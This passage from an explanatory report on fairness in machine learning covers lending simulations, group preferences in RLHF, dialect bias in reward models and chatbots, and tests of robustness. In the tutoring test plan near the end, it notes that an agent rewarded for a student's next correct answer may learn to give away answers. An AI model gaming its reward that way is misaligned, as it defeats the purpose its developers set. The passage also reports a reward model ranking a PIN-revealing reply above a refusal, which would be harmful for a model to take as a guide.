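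The same reasoning applies to people slightly below the break-even point. Valdrighi and colleagues proved a result for the case where fairness means helping the worse-off group, and where approving these marginal applicants makes them cheaper to serve later. For every sufficiently small fairness weight, some larger weight is at least as good for both the lender and fairness in the later population, and strictly better for one of them. If fairness means reducing the gap between groups, the lender may also reject some profitable customers in the advantaged group. The result then holds only if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by rejecting those customers, and the disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the advantaged one.

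In their tests on credit scores, too, small fairness weights did worse than some larger ones. But the comparison covers only results in the later population, not what the extra loans cost in the first round. A lender that doesn't expect to deal with its borrowers again would have no reason to make those loans.

A gain for the lender doesn't prove that borrowers gained, either. If the lender measures its success by accuracy, it can benefit when people default, because defaulting lowers their scores and makes later defaults easier to predict. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore recommend checking separately whether people's chances of repaying improved.

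### What simulations can establish

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations, whose results depend on assumptions about how people respond. Liu and colleagues assume that a default lowers the borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it, while in Eutopia a default has no effect on the borrower's wealth. A group in Eutopia applies less because it has fewer recent approvals and falls behind in wealth, not because rejection directly discourages anyone. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, people leave after repeated unjust rejections or after seeing what happened to their peers. Real data on credit scores or incomes can't show which of these assumptions is right, because they describe people at the start of a simulation and not how they react.

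Palit and colleagues reply that testing a policy in real life would be worse. It would reveal the response, but the lender would have to use policies it expects to fail in order to measure long-term harm. They consider this unethical and incompatible with fair-lending rules.

This is a good reason to start with simulations. One plausible simulation is enough to show that a constraint can do harm, and the result of Liu and colleagues should be read that way. Showing that a policy will help takes much more, because the benefit has to hold for the way people actually respond. The ethical objection is also weaker for policies that seem safe and useful. A lender could offer slightly more loans to applicants near its cutoff, limit its losses, and track those applicants' credit scores and later applications. Even without changing its policy, it could use existing records to estimate how much repayments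 and defaults change people's scores, then replace assumed values in the simulator, such as +75 and −150, with those estimates.

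## Groups with different preferences in training from human feedback

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, with rewards based on people's opinions of the answers. In 2024, Reuel and Ma listed fairness in this kind of training among the gaps in the field. It involves two problems, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. When groups want different answers, training may reflect only the majority's preferences. The model that supplies the rewards may also score some people's language lower, or less accurately, than other people's.

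### From comparisons to a chatbot

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and from examples of good answers, and then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters do this for many prompts.
2. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$.
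3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}.$$

Training picks the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means raters choose A half the time, and a gap of 1 in A's favor means they choose it 73% of the time.

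The third step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a small $\beta$, the model can change a lot to raise its score.

### How one reward model hides a minority

Suppose 90% of raters choose A over B nine times in ten, and the other 10% choose A only one time in ten. In the pooled data, A wins

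$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$$

of the comparisons, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.82/0.18)\approx1.5$. This number contains no trace of the disagreement. The gap would be the same if every rater chose A 82% of the time.

Optimisation then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the best policy gives A with odds of $e^{1.5/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta=1$, 82% of users get A, which matches the raters' choices. At $\beta=0.5$ the share is 95%, and at $\beta=0.1$ only about one user in four million gets B, so members of the minority nearly always get an answer they would choose only 10% of the time.

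Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that, under their assumptions, training with a single reward model leaves a group with distinctive preferences worse off than training for that group alone would. The guaranteed minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the raters shrinks.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Their remedy is to train several reward models and improve the result for whichever group is doing worst. It doesn't need to know anybody's race or sex, because it sorts raters by their choices:

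1. Start with a reward model for each of a fixed number of groups.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.
4. Calculate the average score that the language model's answers get from each reward model, and find the lowest.
5. Update the language model to raise that score, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Then return to step 4.

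The first test used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas no answer can do so in the example of A and B.

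The second test used a model with 7 billion parameters and two groups with different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. It also shows how often the trained language model's answers beat the starting model's when judged by that group's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, so the accuracy columns don't apply to it.

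| Majority-to-minority ratio | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance, and training left the minority with worse answers than before. MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate to 60% without lowering the majority's. On two other pairs of groups, it raised the minority's win rate by about ten points over the single reward model at 10:1.

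These results come from 50 test prompts, and no people took part. GPT-4 simulated the raters from a written description of what each group liked, and it also judged the answers. The algorithm sorted all the simulated raters into the correct groups after four rounds. Real people's preferences are unlikely to divide so neatly, and the groups the algorithm finds may not correspond to groups that face discrimination.

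### Weighting groups without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same worst-group idea to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the model predicts that group's choices badly, so that group counts for more in later updates. It also adds the group's name to the prompt, which lets the model answer different groups differently.

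They tested the algorithm with Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The algorithm put more weight on the two countries whose answers the model initially predicted worst. Compared with training that ignored the groups, it improved accuracy for the country the model predicted worst and narrowed the differences between countries.

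However, the "preferred" answer for each country was its most popular one. If 55% of Egyptians chose one option and 45% another, training used only the first. The method therefore kept countries from being outvoted by other countries, but still ignored minority answers within each country.

A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other. If they split evenly between two answers, no model can predict their choices better than chance, but the algorithm will keep raising their weight, leaving less for other groups. Socially fair clustering has the same problem with groups whose members are more scattered.

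### How much say a small group should have

Chakraborty and colleagues take their egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The rule, which they credit to the economist Amartya Sen, considers only the worst-off group, making it the extreme case of the welfare functions used for long-term fairness.

A less extreme rule is weighted proportional fairness, which Reuel and Ma describe in the context of recommender systems. If $u_i$ is group $i$'s benefit and $w_i$ its weight, the rule maximises

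$$\sum_i w_i\log u_i.$$

Suppose the majority always wants A, the minority always wants B, and a group's benefit is the share of answers that it wanted. With weights equal to the groups' sizes, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Share of A with a 10% minority | Share of A with a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average benefit | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional fairness | 90% | 99% |
| Worst-off group first | 50% | 50% |

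Under the last rule, one person in a hundred has as much influence as the other 99, so half of all answers are ones that 99% of users didn't want. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their version may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance, and offer a setting that trades the worst group's result against the average. *MPO* (2025) describes another compromise, training on a weighted sum of several rewards, but notes that both this approach and MaxMin-RLHF have practical limitations.

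The worst-off group may also be hard to identify. The Bradley-Terry formula determines only the gaps between a group's scores, so subtracting 5 from all of the minority's scores would fit the minority's choices equally well. But the minority would then always look worst off, and MaxMin-RLHF would give everyone B. The algorithm works only if the groups' scores share a common scale, which comparisons between answers can't provide.

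A more basic objection is that some preferences are prejudiced. Suppose the 10% prefer B because it insults a religious minority. A rule that helps the worst-off group would treat this as a neglected preference and give the insult to half of all users. MaxMin-RLHF is especially vulnerable because it forms groups from the raters' choices alone, so a group may consist of people who share a prejudice. A developer can refuse to count such preferences, but has to decide which ones they are. The ratings would look the same if the 10% preferred B because they recognised an insult in A that the majority missed.

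Giving each group its own answers avoids some of these conflicts. If the chatbot gave A to the majority and B to the minority in the original example, 90% of each group would get the answer they prefer. But the developer would need to know each user's group, and one person in ten would get an answer based on a wrong assumption about them. It's also a poor solution for prejudice, because people who prefer answers that insult others would get them.

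### Reward models and African American English

A reward model can disadvantage some groups even when all groups have the same preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English, then checked whether the better answer still got the higher score.

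For example, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and both answers were also rewritten, the model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that the models gave to matching texts in the two dialects. On the rewritten benchmark, every model scored standard American English higher. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written the African American English version, mostly as tweets, six models scored standard American English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference.

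The evidence that reward models generally give the dialect lower scores is therefore mixed. In an earlier check, students who spoke the dialect rated text produced by some of the rewriting rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the lower scores may partly reflect awkward writing. But the human-written texts are not a reliable test either, because they had no prompts and didn't much resemble a chatbot's answers.

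When a prompt was in African American English, all the reward models gave higher scores to replies in standard English. Training on these scores would push chatbots towards standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models also favoured standard English continuations after text in the dialect. It is unclear whether users want chatbots to reply in the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

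Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models make more mistakes on African American English partly because their training data contain little of it. Raters' attitudes may also contribute, since people who don't speak the dialect often perceive it as offensive. More data would help with the shortage but not with raters' attitudes, because the extra ratings would have the same bias.

### Better reward models aren't always less biased

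In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave 27 reward models pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Leading models tended to score the stereotype lower when it concerned race or religion, but higher when it concerned gender or occupation. These tendencies can cancel out, so a model with an average bias near zero may still be biased in every category.

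Twenty-four of the models also had scores on a standard benchmark of reward model quality. Those with higher scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance with so few models but gives no sign that better models avoid gender stereotypes. Results also varied between tests. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail, the one with the least bias on one dataset favoured gender stereotypes most on another.

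This study and the one by Mire and colleagues show that the training signal can be biased. Neither trained a chatbot with the reward models, so they don't show how much of that bias a user would notice.

### Polite about race, prejudiced about dialect

The best-known evidence on finished chatbots comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 12 language models short texts in African American English or standard English and asked what the writer was like. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The prompts didn't mention race.

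The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested associated African American English with more negative traits than any that American participants had named for African Americans in a series of studies since 1933. They also matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. But when asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more positive answers. The contrast was sharpest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback. Their strongest stereotypes were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when only the dialect revealed it. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that feedback training hid the prejudice without removing it.

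Those models are now old, but recent research suggests that the problem persists in some newer ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including DeepSeek-V3, to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models gave worse ratings to the African American English versions, and the gap generally grew when a model saw both dialects together, as it might when ranking job applicants.

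The gap grew further when Kondapally and colleagues named the dialects in the prompt. This seems to contradict the earlier result from Hofmann and colleagues, whose prompts named a group of people instead. Feedback training may have taught models to be careful when a prompt names a group, but not when it names a way of writing. Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated the tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them side by side.

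In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black. When the instructions were in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative on sensitive subjects. A test that counted only refusals would have missed that part of the difference in treatment.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models with sentences from imaginary tenants, neighbours and flatmates. On average, negative words such as "unreliable" were about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English, and 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. These differences were only modestly larger than those from replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". Sometimes opposite words both became more likely, such as "loud" and "quiet" after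 Nigerian Pidgin, which doesn't fit a simple stereotype. The study measured word probabilities, not housing decisions, and didn't compare models before and after feedback training.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A program assigns the reward, so no rater's prejudice can affect it at this stage. But the reward measures only correctness, so it does nothing to preserve what the model learned earlier about avoiding stereotypes.

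*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models with ordinary chatbots of the same type, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often another model classified their answers as stereotyped, with neutral instructions and with instructions that encouraged bias without naming a group.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Instructions encouraging bias |
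|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Trained on worked solutions | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| Trained on a stronger reasoning model's output | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 14.4% | 11.2% |

The increase after reinforcement learning is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate its cause. DeepScaleR, one of the models in the last row, started from a model that had already learned from a stronger model's output. Some of the rise from 4.9% to 14.4% may therefore have happened before reinforcement learning. The results also don't cover the much larger models that most people use.

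Reasoning before answering can reduce bias in other models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models pair words about careers or families with names such as Ben or Julia, and ran 14 similar tests. A score of 1 means every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. Turning on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. These results show what can happen when a model reasons at length, but not what effect the training had. They also measure stereotyped word pairs, which are a different problem from stereotyped answers.

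Automatic checkers can also treat language groups unequally. In Greek, a full stop separates thousands, so 1.500 means fifteen hundred. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a checker marked five of six correct answers wrong because they used the Greek format. The paper also cites evidence that training can make models revert to reasoning in their dominant language. In one small model, rewarding only accuracy eliminated consistent use of the intended language, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without reducing accuracy.

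A biased checker can even stop a model from learning. A common training method has the model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. If the checker rejects every answer because of formatting, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) describes a training run with no usable signal because all the answers in each batch got the same reward. It also argues that making the model more accurate doesn't make the checker less biased, so developers need to measure that bias separately.

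These studies show how training on checkable tasks could increase differences between groups, but not that it does so in current leading chatbots. Establishing that would require testing the same model before and after this training with users from different groups.

### What developers report

Kini and colleagues also reviewed which risks developers covered in the technical reports and system cards that describe a new model's tests. The reports for OpenAI's o1, GPT-4 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 included tests of stereotypes or bias. Those for the open models Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepScaleR, s1 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 did not. The review records only whether a report covered the subject, so a developer could get credit for a single average score. Racial and gender biases can cancel out in such an average, and a test that names each group can miss prejudice about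 dialect.

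## What a method must show before it counts as robust

A fairness method is robust if it still reduces the harm it was designed to reduce when the data are incomplete, wrong or out of date. Researchers have tested few clustering or reinforcement-learning methods this way.

### Enough people in each group

A lender can't show that its approval rates for two groups are about equal unless it has enough people in both to notice a difference. The usual estimate of the number needed in each group is

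$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(z_1+z_2)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the approval rate and $\delta$ is the smallest gap worth detecting. The value $z_1=1.96$ allows a 5% chance of finding a gap where there is none, and $z_2=0.84$ gives an 80% chance of finding a gap that exists (the test's power). For a gap of 5 percentage points and rates near 50%, $n$ is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84/0.0025, or about 1,600 people per group.

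A lender needs about 1,600 people per group to detect a gap of 5 points, and four times as many to detect a gap of 2.5 points. Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay, so if 40% of a group would repay, the lender needs about 4,000 applicants from that group to detect the 5-point gap. If the lender compares ten pairs of groups, it needs about 2,700 people per group instead of 1,600 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

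Extra data on the majority can't make up for a small minority sample. A lender with 200 minority applicants can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 10 points, however many other applicants it has. The PowerED records on opioid counselling covered ten Hispanic patients and 197 others, so a test with the same power could detect only gaps of about 45 points or more.

Finding no significant gap doesn't show that the groups are equal. If a lender measures no gap between two groups of 200 applicants each, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 10 percentage points in each direction. The MaxMin-RLHF experiment used 50 test prompts, so the interval for each win rate extends about 14 points in each direction. That is nearly as large as the minority group's reported improvement from 45% to 60%.

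### Estimating the results of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using data gathered under an old one. The simplest approach is to find recorded histories (each person's sequence of states, actions and rewards) in which the old policy took the same actions the new one would have taken.

Suppose there are 10,000 histories of ten steps each, and the old policy chose between two actions at random at every step. The new policy picks the same action half the time, so the probability that a history matches it at all ten steps is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and about ten histories match. If a minority makes up 10% of the people, about one of those ten histories comes from a member of it.

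Importance weighting makes these few histories represent everyone. It estimates the new policy's average return as

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}\right)G_i,$$

where $G_i$ is the return in history $i$. Each matching step contributes a factor of 1/0.5 = 2, so a complete match has a weight of 1,024, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero. The estimate is right on average, but for the minority it depends on about one person. There is a 38% chance that none of the 1,000 minority histories match, in which case the estimated return is zero. If two match, the estimate is about twice those two people's average return.

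Doubly robust estimation can reduce this noise. It predicts everyone's return with a model and uses the weighted records only to correct its errors. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses it to estimate both the reward and the fairness constraint. But a model trained mostly on the majority may be least accurate for the minority, which also has the fewest matching records to correct the model's errors.

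The problem is much milder for bandits, which don't model any effect of one decision on the next. With one decision per person, about 5,000 of the 10,000 histories match, including 500 from the minority. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) used bandit methods and offline evaluation to assess 43,000 hints and other kinds of help in an online tutoring system.

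Weighting past records cannot show the results of actions the old policy never took, such as loans to people below a fixed cutoff, but a lender can still calculate the lowest and highest possible results. Suppose a new policy would approve 500 people, of whom 400 resemble past borrowers and 100 are of a type the lender has never approved. If the 400 repay at the past borrowers' rate of 90%, the overall repayment rate must be between 72% (none of the 100 repay) and 92% (all of them do). Developers should therefore report, for each group, how many matching records they have and how many of the new decisions have no precedent.

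### A guarantee beyond the training data

A policy can look fair by luck on the data that a developer used to choose it. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, addressed this for bandits that learn from past records. Users of their algorithm, RobinHood, define fairness as a quantity $g$ that is zero or less when a policy is fair. For a tutoring system whose pass rates should differ by at most 5 points between two groups, $g$ would be $|\text{rate}_A-\text{rate}_B|-0.05$. The algorithm then has four steps:

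1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a policy with a high estimated reward that seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound $U$ on that policy's $g$. The true value may exceed $U$ with a probability of at most $\delta$, such as 5%.
4. Return the policy if $U\le0$. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

RobinHood returns an unfair policy only if $g$ is above zero and the bound $U$ isn't, which means the bound was too low. The chance of this is at most $\delta$, because step 2 didn't use the records that produced the bound.

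Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system with real users, the German Credit data and COMPAS. In each case, it found fair policies that performed about as well as those from other bandit algorithms. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS (2019) noted that some of the other algorithms came close to RobinHood's failure rate when they had more data. The guarantee therefore seems most valuable when data are scarce, but that is also when RobinHood is most likely to return no policy.

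RobinHood can need a great deal of data. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the bounds it can use, the tutoring requirement takes about 3,500 students per group in the second part of the data, even if the measured gap is zero. Student's t-test needs only about 2,000 if pass rates are near 50%, but it assumes that the averages follow a bell curve. Both figures assume that the developer can observe the new policy's results directly. If the developer has to use importance weights of up to 2, as for a single choice between two random actions, Hoeffding's inequality needs 14,000 students per group, and with the ten-step weights of 1,024 it needs nearly 4 billion. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* also describes RobinHood as hard to scale to large datasets and warns that its strict guarantee might severely reduce performance.

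The proof assumes that future users come from the same population as the recorded ones. Another reviewer objected that the paper didn't discuss whether the old policy had taken the actions the new policy would take. The same reviewer suggested returning a random policy instead of no policy, since random choice satisfies many fairness requirements. But random hints could be bad for everyone, and after a refusal the developer at least knows to collect more data. However, a refusal also leaves the current policy in place, and that policy may never have been tested for fairness.

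### Missing or wrong group labels

A developer can't run any of these tests without data on who belongs to which group. Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, note that an American bank may not be allowed to store sensitive attributes, so it may have to infer them. Their method accepts a probability $p_v$ that person $v$ belongs to a group, and limits the group's expected share of each cluster $C$:

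$$l\le\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v\in C}p_v\le u.$$

The fair clustering method tested by Esmaeili and colleagues keeps the centres from ordinary clustering and reassigns people to them, as the algorithm by Bera and colleagues does. With two groups, the expected number of members of a group in a cluster misses its limit by at most one. Esmaeili and colleagues used the Bank data, with marital status as the protected attribute, and made its labels only 70% or 80% accurate. Ordinary clustering missed the limits by up to 25 expected members, and the fair method fixed this while raising the clustering objective by less than 2%.

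The increase was small partly because the labels were uncertain. When the labels were completely random, everyone had the same probability, so every cluster met the limits automatically and there was no increase. The increase grew as the labels became more accurate. A low price of fairness can therefore mean that an algorithm has too little information to balance the groups.

An expected share can also be far from the real one. Suppose each person in a cluster of ten has a 50% chance of belonging to the minority, so the expected share is 50%. If the chances are independent, the actual number is between four and six about two thirds of the time. But if the bank inferred each person's group from their surname, and all ten have the same surname, the cluster may contain ten members of the minority or none, with the same expected share.

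Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, replaced the probabilities with a limit on the number of mistakes. In a simple version, each group's records may wrongly include up to $m$ people and wrongly leave out up to $m$ others. If a cluster has $c$ recorded members of a group, it must satisfy

$$\frac{c+m}{|C|}\le u\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c-m}{|C|}\ge l.$$

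These conditions hold wherever the mistakes are, even if they are all in one cluster. With $m=5$, a cluster of 100 people with 40 recorded women has between 35 and 45 women, but a cluster of ten with four recorded women could have anywhere from none to nine. The algorithm therefore tends to form fewer, larger clusters as $m$ rises, and its k-center cost goes up.

Duppala and colleagues tested values of $m$ from 1% to 10% of the data. Wrong labels put clusters from earlier fair methods as much as 60 percentage points outside their limits, and could leave a cluster with no members of a group. The new method's violations were zero or near zero. However, its guarantee applies only to k-center and is pessimistic if the mistakes are spread evenly. The user must also estimate $m$, perhaps by asking a random sample of customers which group they belong to and comparing their answers with the records.

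### Deliberately altered labels

Some group labels may be wrong because somebody changed them. Fair clustering algorithms use these labels to decide whom to move, so false labels can make the algorithms move the wrong people. *Robust Fair Clustering* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can alter some people's recorded groups and see the resulting clusters, but doesn't know which algorithm produced them.

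For example, a customer segment has 50 women and 50 men, and an attacker relabels 15 of the men as women. The records now show 65 women and 35 men. To restore the balance, the algorithm swaps 15 people recorded as women for 15 men from another segment. If the 15 people it removes are actually women, the segment ends up with 35 women and 65 men, although the records show 50 of each.

Chhabra and colleagues found this weakness in several published algorithms. When they altered 15% of the labels in a collection of photographs, the balance score of the fairlet method by Backurs and colleagues fell from 0.48 to 0.06 among the unaltered records. Random changes lowered it to 0.21, so careless record-keeping could also seriously reduce balance. Measures of clustering quality changed much less, so a developer who monitored only those might not notice the problem.

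The two "groups" in this collection were photographs taken with different cameras, so the test shows that the algorithm is fragile, but it does not show what would happen to people. An outsider would also find it hard to change 15% of a bank's records. The risk is more realistic if customers report their own group and can gain by misreporting it.

Chhabra and colleagues propose a defence that first runs ordinary k-means many times on random samples of the data, without group labels, and records how often each pair of people ends up in the same cluster. A neural network then forms balanced clusters that keep frequent pairs together. The results stayed much fairer under attack than those of the other methods, but the researchers tested the defence only against their own attack, and it has no theoretical guarantee. The method by Duppala and colleagues has a theoretical guarantee for k-center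 that covers any attack within the limit on mistakes.

### Changed conditions

Guarantees based on past records may no longer hold once people or institutions change their behaviour. FairSense, a simulation tool by She and colleagues, can show which changes deserve the most attention. It fits a regression to the simulated results and ranks design choices and assumptions about the world, singly and in pairs, by how much of the variation in unfairness they explain.

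| Simulated system | Combinations | Most influential factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Whether the lender maximises profit or equalises opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Police patrols | 105 | Share of crimes that police discover outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

In the policing simulation, the average measure of unequal patrols rose from 0.7% to 21.5%, and it rose less when police discovered more of the crime outside hotspots. A police department using such a system would therefore have good reason to measure that discovery rate. The analysis can also be quick. For lending, 33 well-chosen combinations gave nearly the same ranking as all 768, in six minutes instead of more than two hours.

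The ranking depends on the ranges the developer chooses, because a factor that barely varies in the simulations can't explain much. It also depends on how the developer measures unfairness. She and colleagues ranked the lending factors by how far the gap in approval rates rose above its starting level, and the profit-maximising lender did best. But a lender that starts with a large gap and keeps it would get a perfect score on this measure. A developer should therefore also report the size of the gap and the results of individual runs, which varied widely in the Eutopia simulator.

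She and her colleagues didn't check their simulations against real outcomes, and they consider such a check very difficult and ethically questionable. Their results for lending and policing agree with those of earlier mathematical models, but those models make similar assumptions.

### A test plan for two systems

The plan below is for a lender that sends different offers to different customer segments, and for a tutoring agent that chooses hints, like the one Schmucker and colleagues built. "Reliable customers" are those who have made every payment on time for two years.

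| | Customer segments | Tutoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Reliable customers in one group miss out on a cheaper loan | Students who are still learning English fall further behind in maths |
| Baseline | The current segments, ordinary k-means, and the same offer to every reliable customer | The current hints |
| Groups | Sex, ethnicity and age | Home language, family income and disability |
| Horizon | Two rounds of offers and a year of repayments | One school year and a test the following autumn |
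| Stress tests | Alter 1%, 5% and 15% of group labels, both at random and to do the most damage; repeat with new starting centres | Count matching records per group; simulate students who give up after poor hints, and a new curriculum |
| Field check | Assign customers at random to the old or new segments | Assign students at random to the old or new agent |
| Stopping rule | Go back if the gap in offers widens by 5 points, or missed payments in any group rise by 2 points | Go back if any group's pass rate on a monthly quiz falls by 5 points |

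The harm comes first because clusters can satisfy a fairness constraint and still leave every group worse off, as Dickerson and colleagues showed. The harm should be something people would recognise as a loss, such as extra miles to a polling place. The lender needs the third baseline because a company that can afford to make everyone the same offer may not need segments at all. If the lender tries to remove group information before clustering, its stress tests should check whether that information can still be recovered.

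The lender's field check needs more people than the earlier formula gives, because it compares two gaps, one under each system. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap between two groups takes about 3,100 reliable customers from each group under each system, or around 12,500 in total. If a group is too small for this, the check would need a longer trial or data from several lenders.

The tutoring agent's reward must not include the autumn test. An agent that earns reward when a student gets the next question right may learn to choose hints that give away the answer. Before the trial, the developer can run a safety test like RobinHood's on past records, treating each hint as a separate decision, but only the trial can show whether the hints work together over a year.

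Both organisations should fix their review dates and thresholds in advance. Checking the results five times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, raises the overall chance to about 14%. They may accept that risk when looking for harm, because they can easily go back to the old system, but they shouldn't accept it when deciding whether to announce a success.

### If no method can pass every test

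No method could pass every test someone might propose. Fairness requirements conflict with one another, some groups are too small to study precisely, and a model may be replaced before a five-year check is complete. A strict standard also favours the system already in use, which may be worse and may never have been tested.

These are reasons not to demand a perfect score, but they don't justify skipping the tests. The plan above tests whether the method reduces one named harm compared with the existing system, which goes through the same measurements, and whether it causes serious new harm. The method doesn't have to satisfy every definition of fairness. Even a failed test is useful because it shows where not to rely on the method. A hospital with data on only ten Hispanic patients can say that its evidence doesn't cover them and have clinicians review each decision about them.

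The amount of testing should depend on what people could lose and how easily the organisation can undo a mistake. For newsletter segments or music recommendations, it is probably enough to count outcomes by group, repeat the analysis with some labels altered, and launch the system in a way the company can reverse. The tutoring agent needs more testing because a lost school year is hard to make up, but a randomised trial of reasonable hints is acceptable.

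For loans, medical care and bail, a developer should also have enough people in each group, a safety test on held-out records, worst-case estimates for unprecedented decisions, and outcome data that the system didn't produce. A randomised trial may be unethical if one option is probably worse for the people who get it. In that case, the developer can run the new system alongside the old one without acting on the new system's decisions, and examine the cases where their decisions differ. This won't show how people would respond to the new decisions, so the first real changes should be small and close to the existing cutoff, where the two options seem about equally good for the person affected.
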